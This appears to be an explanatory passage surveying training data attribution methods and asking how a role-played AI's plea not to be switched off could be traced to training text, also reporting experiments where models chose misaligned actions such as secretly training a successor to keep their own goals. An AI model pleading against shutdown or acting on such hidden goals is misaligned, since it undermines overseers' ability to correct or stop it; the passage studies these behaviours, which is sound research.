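The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influence using pretrained models, all smaller than the assistant's own model. Their results concern how pretraining made a reply possible and don't explain why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

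*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how strongly a persona's attributes affect a model's answers before and after fine-tuning on example replies. In OLMo 3, the effect grew for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. An influence score from the base model may therefore be a poor guide to how the chat model plays the same character.

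The scores also cover only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. Grosse and colleagues held fixed the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. MLP layers contain most of the parameters, but the scores probably miss any influence that passes through attention.

The order of phrases in a training sentence has a surprisingly large effect on its influence. One test measured the influence of made-up training sentences about a fictional president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, on a prompt that ends just before his name. Sentences that mentioned his office before his name had a strong influence, even when the wording varied. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone.

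Order also mattered for translation. English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin task. With the order reversed, the same text scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

In the role-play, the captain threatens Orrin before Orrin pleads, but stories don't always follow that order. A novel that opens with a computer's plea and reveals the threat a page later might get a low score, even if it taught the model something about such scenes. Grosse and colleagues note that full training might generalise across word orders in ways their method doesn't capture.

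It is also hard to know which feature of a reply a document influenced. Kowal and colleagues (2026), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that standard influence scores tend to identify documents about general concepts in a query rather than the specific trait under study. The Hal scene might rank highly because it is a polite conversation with a computer rather than because the computer wants company.

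Comparing two replies could help. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a document's influence on one text from its influence on another that differs only in the feature of interest. For Orrin, this would be

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(\text{doc}) = \mathcal{I}(\text{doc}, \text{Orrin pleads}) - \mathcal{I}(\text{doc}, \text{Orrin consents})$$

A story about a machine that wants to survive should score well above zero, while a story that only makes ship's computers sound courteous should score close to zero because it should affect both replies about equally. The two replies would need similar lengths and wording, or the difference could reflect style.

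### Adding a full exact-match search

An exact-match search like the one Liu and colleagues use would test the claim about missing copies much more directly. It covers the whole corpus without using a word-overlap filter to choose candidates, so it could find even a line of common words that occurs only once.

Nobody outside Anthropic can run this search on the original training data, because Anthropic has not published it. A researcher could search for the three replies in an open corpus, but only one collected before the paper came out in 2023, such as the Pile. The paper prints the replies in full, so a later web snapshot may contain them word for word.

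Repeating the experiment on an open model would be better. No one seems to have published a repetition of the role-play queries on such a model, although a recent one would be easy to miss. The closest work is *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which applies EK-FAC to the 1-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2 and five other small models. For each query, it scores 100,000 web documents, cut to 300 tokens each, and also ranks them with BM25.

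Scoring these documents for one query took about 16 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 10 million excerpts would take 1,600 hours, and OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens would take about 2.5 million hours. Newer hardware and shared gradients would greatly reduce these times, but scoring the whole corpus would still be impractical for most researchers.

Checking the scores by retraining takes even more computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small models learn grammar, fitting EK-FAC and scoring the training text took 190 processor hours. Training the models took about 5,700 hours on faster processors, and 270 of the 275 models were trained only to check what happened when sentences were removed. A model that can play Orrin convincingly would have to be much larger.

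A practical study could search the full corpus for exact matches and calculate influence scores for a much smaller set of documents. Using both methods makes sense because *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that people could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim. The smaller set should include passages retrieved by meaning as well as by shared words, so that stories about pleading machines have a chance to appear. It also needs a large random sample of other text, because if every candidate is a story about a machine that fears being switched off, the highest-scoring document will be such a story regardless of what the model learned from.

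## Testing search and gradient attribution on controlled training data

Suppose an exact-match search finds the phrase "for eleven years" from Orrin's reply in a company history, while a gradient-based method ranks a story about a pleading robot first. The search has found shared wording, and the gradient method has estimated how a small change in training would affect the model. Neither result shows that the robot story affected the reply. Testing that requires retraining the model without the story and checking whether Orrin still pleads.

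Influence estimates need checking. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

Because retraining is sensitive to randomness, researchers average over several runs. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this average from an explanation of why one particular model behaved as it did. The robot story could matter on average and still have had little effect on the model that wrote Orrin's plea.

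Retraining a large model for every suspected document would also cost far too much. Researchers have therefore built smaller tests in which they know where the model learned something because they added it to the training data themselves.

### Word overlap and exact spans

Most of these tests compare gradient-based methods with BM25, and none described here includes an exact-span search. The difference matters for dialogue because BM25 ignores word order. BM25 would give the sentence "Before you do this, Captain, let me see the lights of the harbour" a very high score as a match for Orrin's plea. An exact-span search would return only fragments of it, such as "me see the" and "you do this".

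BM25 can also miss a copy that an exact-span search would find. It lowers the scores of long documents, so a novel that contains Orrin's whole plea once could rank below a short web page that repeats "Captain" and "harbour" many times.

A good result for BM25 therefore means that shared vocabulary helped to find the source. It isn't evidence about long matching spans.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

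In the first of these tests, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, 2022) looked for facts that the model mT5 didn't know and fine-tuned it on sentences that stated them. When the model later gave the right answer, they knew which sentences had probably taught it.

Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank, averaged over the test queries. A query scores 1 if the first correct sentence is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/10 if it is tenth. BM25 averaged 0.78. TracIn, a gradient-based method, averaged 0.49 with gradients from fine-tuning and 0.62 with gradients from pretraining, even though its task was easier because it ranked only the correct sentences and about 300 others.

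Akyürek and colleagues then repeated the test with invented facts about numbered entities and varied the entities' names, so that the same one could appear as "entity-4" or "IV-entity". This time TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. So BM25's lead in the first test came partly from sentences that used the same words as the questions. It also came partly from what Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. Once a model has learned a fact, further training on it produces almost no gradient, which leaves little for a gradient-based method to detect.

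Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) moved the test to a full pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, calculates a gradient for each training passage, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers and scales all the gradients to the same length, because otherwise long and irrelevant passages tend to rank first. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and ranked all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts.

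They also distinguished whether a passage states the fact from whether it influences the model's answer. They measured influence with a "tail-patch" test, in which they gave the finished model one more training step on the passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Finds passages that state the fact (mean reciprocal rank) | Change in the answer's probability |
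|---|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares passages by meaning | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state a fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90%.

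Many of the influential passages contained hints from which the model could guess the answer. When the question was a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died, which was Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Some results were irrelevant, such as an advertisement for a comics podcast when the question was where Cadillac was founded.

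The tail-patch test favors TrackStar, though, because it measures something very close to what TrackStar calculates. A training step moves the model's parameters roughly along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by comparing gradients. Chang and colleagues used the test because retraining the model would have taken too much compute.

The same may be true of role-play. Stories from which the model learned how ship's computers beg could have affected Orrin's reply more than a page that contains it word for word.

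### Invented facts in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Real corpora make it hard to tell why a method fails, because they mix repetition, misleading wording and facts the model already knew. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to vary these factors one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on facts that exist nowhere else.

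In one task, the documents describe functions that each always return the same value. The functions' names are new tokens, so they can't have appeared in the pretraining data. The test question might be "The output of f2(67) is", a wording that no document about f2 uses. In the other task, the documents give made-up rules for sorting objects, such as choosing a vehicle's queue by whether it has stalled.

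The researchers measured each method's recall. If 50 documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that rank in the method's top 50.

With one document per function, TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, had a recall of about 0.9, and EK-FAC had a recall of 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. No other gradient-based method exceeded 0.35. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

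BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the words in the rules are distinctive. A question about f2 and a document about f2 share a token that hardly any other documents contain. But the rarest word in Orrin's plea is probably "harbour", which occurs in millions of documents unrelated to machines that plead.

Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents worded exactly like the test question but about a different function. These reduced TRAK's recall to zero and lowered EK-FAC's. An exact-span search that ranked matches by length would probably fail here too, because a distractor shares the long phrase "The output of" with the question, while the right document may share only the function's name. OLMoTrace's preference for rare tokens should help in this artificial case, but less with dialogue.

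### Why the gradient scores failed, and a repair

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two features of the standard calculation. One is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them may carry the fact. Suppose 5 tokens in a 200-token document have a score of 8 each and the rest have zero. The average is 0.2. An irrelevant document in which every token scores 0.3 would rank higher. If we average only each document's ten best tokens, the relevant document scores 4 and the irrelevant one still scores 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

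The other feature is the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the standard loss and the alternative that they tried are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nlo}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The alternative is the negative log-odds of the token. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{nlo}}$$

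The factor $(1-p)$ nearly eliminates the gradient from any token that the model predicts with confidence. A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds gradient, while one with a probability of 0.5 keeps half. Once a model has learned a fact well, it often assigns high probability to the tokens that state that fact.

Using the log-odds gradient and keeping only the top tokens solves much of the problem. The table shows recall for the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients without a Hessian, on one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per function.

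| Tokens counted | Standard loss | Negative log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Recall measures only whether a method found the documents the researchers had planted. To test whether highly ranked documents affected the model's accuracy, the researchers removed them from Akyürek and colleagues' factual dataset and retrained the model with eight random seeds. At the largest removal, switching to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, switching to log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased it from 30% to 46%. The repaired scores therefore identified documents that the model depended on more. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so the log-odds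 gradient looks like the more reliable of the two repairs.

It is unclear how much of this would help with Orrin, because every answer in the benchmark is a single token and his plea has about 25. A model may also learn a manner of speaking from a whole scene rather than from a few decisive tokens. The sorting rules, which depend on several words, worked better with more tokens. Keeping only the top tokens for a role-played line might also bring back the irrelevant-looking sequences that Grosse and colleagues set aside because one or two tokens had nearly all the influence.

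### Similar form, different content

A gradient-based method can also score a document highly because its format resembles the reply's. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) took questions from five benchmarks and wrote the answers in seven formats, including yes or no, multiple-choice letters and JSON. This let them compare examples that shared only a task or only a format.

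After correction for noise, gradients from different tasks with the same kind of answer had a similarity of about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Gradients from the same questions with different kinds of answer had a similarity of about 0. The pattern held for eight models from four families, and from early pretraining checkpoints to the finished chat model.

The same bias appears in LESS, a method for choosing training data that selects examples whose gradients resemble those of a target test. When the target was a multiple-choice test, the share of examples with a letter as the answer was 3.7 times as high in the data LESS selected as in the available data.

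The worry with Orrin is that a short first-person speech in quotation marks will match other such speeches regardless of topic.

Kim and colleagues studied question-and-answer examples, and they note that earlier work on pretraining documents and written replies involves a different comparison. They also compared gradients without a Hessian. EK-FAC's correction might reduce the weight of features common to most dialogue, but that may not be enough. Chang and colleagues corrected for the Hessian and still got passages that mostly matched the question's template, until they also corrected for the task.

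A researcher can test whether a shared dialogue format explains the ranking by rewriting Orrin's plea as reported speech or as an entry in the ship's log. If the same stories stay near the top, the format is a poor explanation. The translation test by Grosse and colleagues is similar, but translating a speech doesn't change its format.

### Removing documents and retraining

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) tested attribution on literary style, which is closer to role-play than facts are. Its method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model to make the generated text more probable and another to make it less probable, then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. The idea is that if learning the output changes how well the model predicts a passage, learning the passage probably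 changed how likely the output was.

One experiment trained a small model on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books and had it continue sentences from the same authors. For four of the generated texts, the experiment removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages chosen by each method and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages increased the loss on the generated text more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

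In one example, the model continued a line from a battle in Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*. DABGO and Gecko both picked another first-person battle scene from the same book. BM25 picked a scene from a different novel in which someone leaves a disagreeable performance, and TrackStar picked a page about imagination from a public speaking manual. BM25's word matching was a poor way to find a similar voice here, and TrackStar, a gradient-based method, did no better.

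This evidence is still thin, because it covers only four texts and the generated battle scene is barely coherent. Each training passage also overlapped its neighbours by half, so removing one passage left nearly all of its words in the data. The measured effects may therefore be too small. Even so, no other experiment described here has removed fictional prose and checked what happened to a model's own fiction.

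*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deleting influential fine-tuning examples with giving them more weight and with rewriting their responses. For Orrin, a researcher could keep every story about a ship's computer but rewrite the ending so that the computer agrees to be switched off instead of pleading. The corpus would have as much fiction as before and nearly the same vocabulary, so any change in Orrin's behaviour would be easier to connect with the pleading than after deletion.

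Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, show how to combine an influence score with a direct test. Volunteers had added passages on animal welfare to Wikipedia. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated ones, in five different orders. They then estimated each passage's influence with MAGIC, a method that works back through the whole training run.

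In every run, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same companies, four to six of the ten did, as expected by chance. The researchers also trained a separate model on each kind of passage. The one trained on the volunteers' text predicted other text about animal welfare 32% better than the one trained on the unrelated passages.

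The unrelated questions about the same companies are worth copying. If a story about Hal scores highly for HAL's plea, a researcher should check whether it scores just as highly for HAL's report on the engines. If it does, the score probably reflects the character's name. Brazilek and colleagues warn that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot says. Their controls were random Wikipedia passages, so the test also can't separate the effect of the volunteers' framing from the effect of animal welfare as a topic.

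### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment with text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI systems.

One model was trained on data without documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, negatively. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which was replaced with repeated text from the rest. Two other models were trained on the full data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One set of synthetic documents described AIs that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other described AIs that behaved well. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

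They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, such as training a successor to follow its developers' goals or secretly training it to keep the model's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions that had synthetic documents on similar scenarios | Questions that had none |
|---|---:|---:|
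| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test of abstraction, because nobody wrote documents for those scenarios. Removing text about AI nearly halved the misaligned choices there, and adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs almost eliminated them. Adding text about badly behaved AIs made no difference there, perhaps because the ordinary web already contains plenty of it.

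An exact-match search couldn't have found this effect. The researchers supplied both answers, so the models had no wording to copy, and the relevant documents shared a type of behaviour with the questions rather than exact wording. A gradient-based method might have given many of those documents slightly positive scores, but it would not have shown the effect of removing them all at once.

Some of the differences persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on additional text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the unfiltered one. An influence score computed on a base model could therefore have the wrong sign for the chat model.

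The experiment is limited as evidence about role-play. The filter removed technical writing about AI along with the fiction, so we can't say that stories about HAL caused any of the change. The error bars show variation across eight versions of each prompt, not across repeated training runs. A model that picks the cooperative option as an assistant might still plead for its life when a user asks it to play Orrin, since good role-play sometimes requires a character to behave badly.

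### Building a persona during pretraining

Minder and colleagues added first-person reflections to pretraining documents, so the persona itself spoke in the training text. A separate model, guided by a written list of values called a constitution, wrote these reflections on documents from Dolma 3. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier rated harmful and half from harmless ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. A special marker before each reflection showed that the speaker had changed, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training.

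The comparison was designed to isolate the effect of when a model sees the comments. One model saw them throughout pretraining, and another saw them only near the end. At that stage, the second model saw the annotated documents again but learned only from the comments, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens. Other models saw no comments, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents.

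Besides the moral dilemmas, the researchers measured whether the model chose answers that fit the constitution and whether it resisted attempts to make it comply with harmful requests. Comments from the start also worked best for following the constitution. At 3 billion parameters, they cut misaligned choices in the dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. These models also prioritized truthfulness and justice when values conflicted, while the others prioritized learning and creativity. Late comments were enough for resisting harmful requests.

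This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding their synthetic documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. The results may differ because those documents showed AIs acting in scenarios like those in many of the test questions, whereas the comments expressed general values that the model had to apply to new dilemmas. This is only a guess, since the models also differed in size and post-training.

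Another test by Minder and colleagues comes closest to tracing a particular output. The comments sometimes cited articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles in turn, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it. The model pretrained on the comments still cited the article, on average 21% as often as it did after post-training on all the examples, while the model pretrained without the comments never cited it.

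An exact-match search would find those citations in the pretraining data but not in the reduced post-training data. That match alone would not show that the pretraining text caused the model to produce the citations. The comparison with the second model does show this, because the citations disappear without the comments. A study of HAL could test a catchphrase the same way, by removing it from one stage of training at a time.

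The form of the comments also mattered. In tests on the smaller model, third-person comments and plain summaries barely changed how well the model followed the constitution. This might mean that stories in which a machine speaks for itself shape Orrin more than articles about such machines do. But the post-training replies also contained first-person reflections, so the first-person comments may have worked better simply because they matched those replies more closely.

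### A controlled test for role-play

None of these experiments involves prompting a model to play a character and then tracing the character's lines to training data. A fairly small study could do this by combining their designs.

The researcher would invent a kind of character with an arbitrary habit, for example lighthouse machines that always mention a debt before they ask for anything. She would write 50 short stories that show the habit in different words, and repeat one distinctive speech in several of them. She would also write 50 distractor stories in which other machines use similar phrases but never mention a debt. After checking that a model doesn't already have the habit, she would fine-tune it on all 100 stories and have it play a new lighthouse machine in a new scene.

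If the character recites the distinctive speech, exact-span search should find it in the training data. If the character mentions a debt in new words, the search should find nothing useful, and the gradient-based method should rank the 50 stories above the distractors. Retraining without the highest-ranked stories would show whether the habit depended on them. The researcher would also have to remove random stories in a separate run, because losing any training data might weaken the habit.

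Such a test would take little compute compared with pretraining. The main set of attribution runs for the Controlled Attribution Benchmark took about 2,400 GPU-hours, while Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 for each model. But learning a character from fine-tuning on 100 stories is much simpler than learning one from millions of documents, so a method that passes could still fail on a real corpus.

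The table compares the evidence each method provides about a single role-played line. The storage estimate for gradients assumes that Dolma 3 would need as much space per token as TrackStar's index, which takes up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | What it lets us claim about the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span search | Copied wording, even if it occurs only once in the corpus | Reworded copies, shared ideas, and any effect on the model | A few seconds per reply with the tool from Liu and colleagues; 52 terabytes to index Dolma 3 | These words occur in this training document |
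| BM25 | Documents that share rare words with the line, in any order | Paraphrases, and famous lines made of common words | Low; it needs a word index but no access to the model | This document uses similar vocabulary |
| Gradient-based attribution | Documents likely to make the line more probable, even in different words | Small effects from very many documents; it may also confuse form with content | A gradient for every document; over 3,000 terabytes to store them for Dolma 3 | More training on this document would probably make the line more likely |
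| Training on changed data | The effect of a chosen group of texts on what the model does | Which document in the group mattered, and any text that nobody thought to change | About 20,000 processor hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model | Models trained without these texts produce such lines less often, if the experiment finds a drop |
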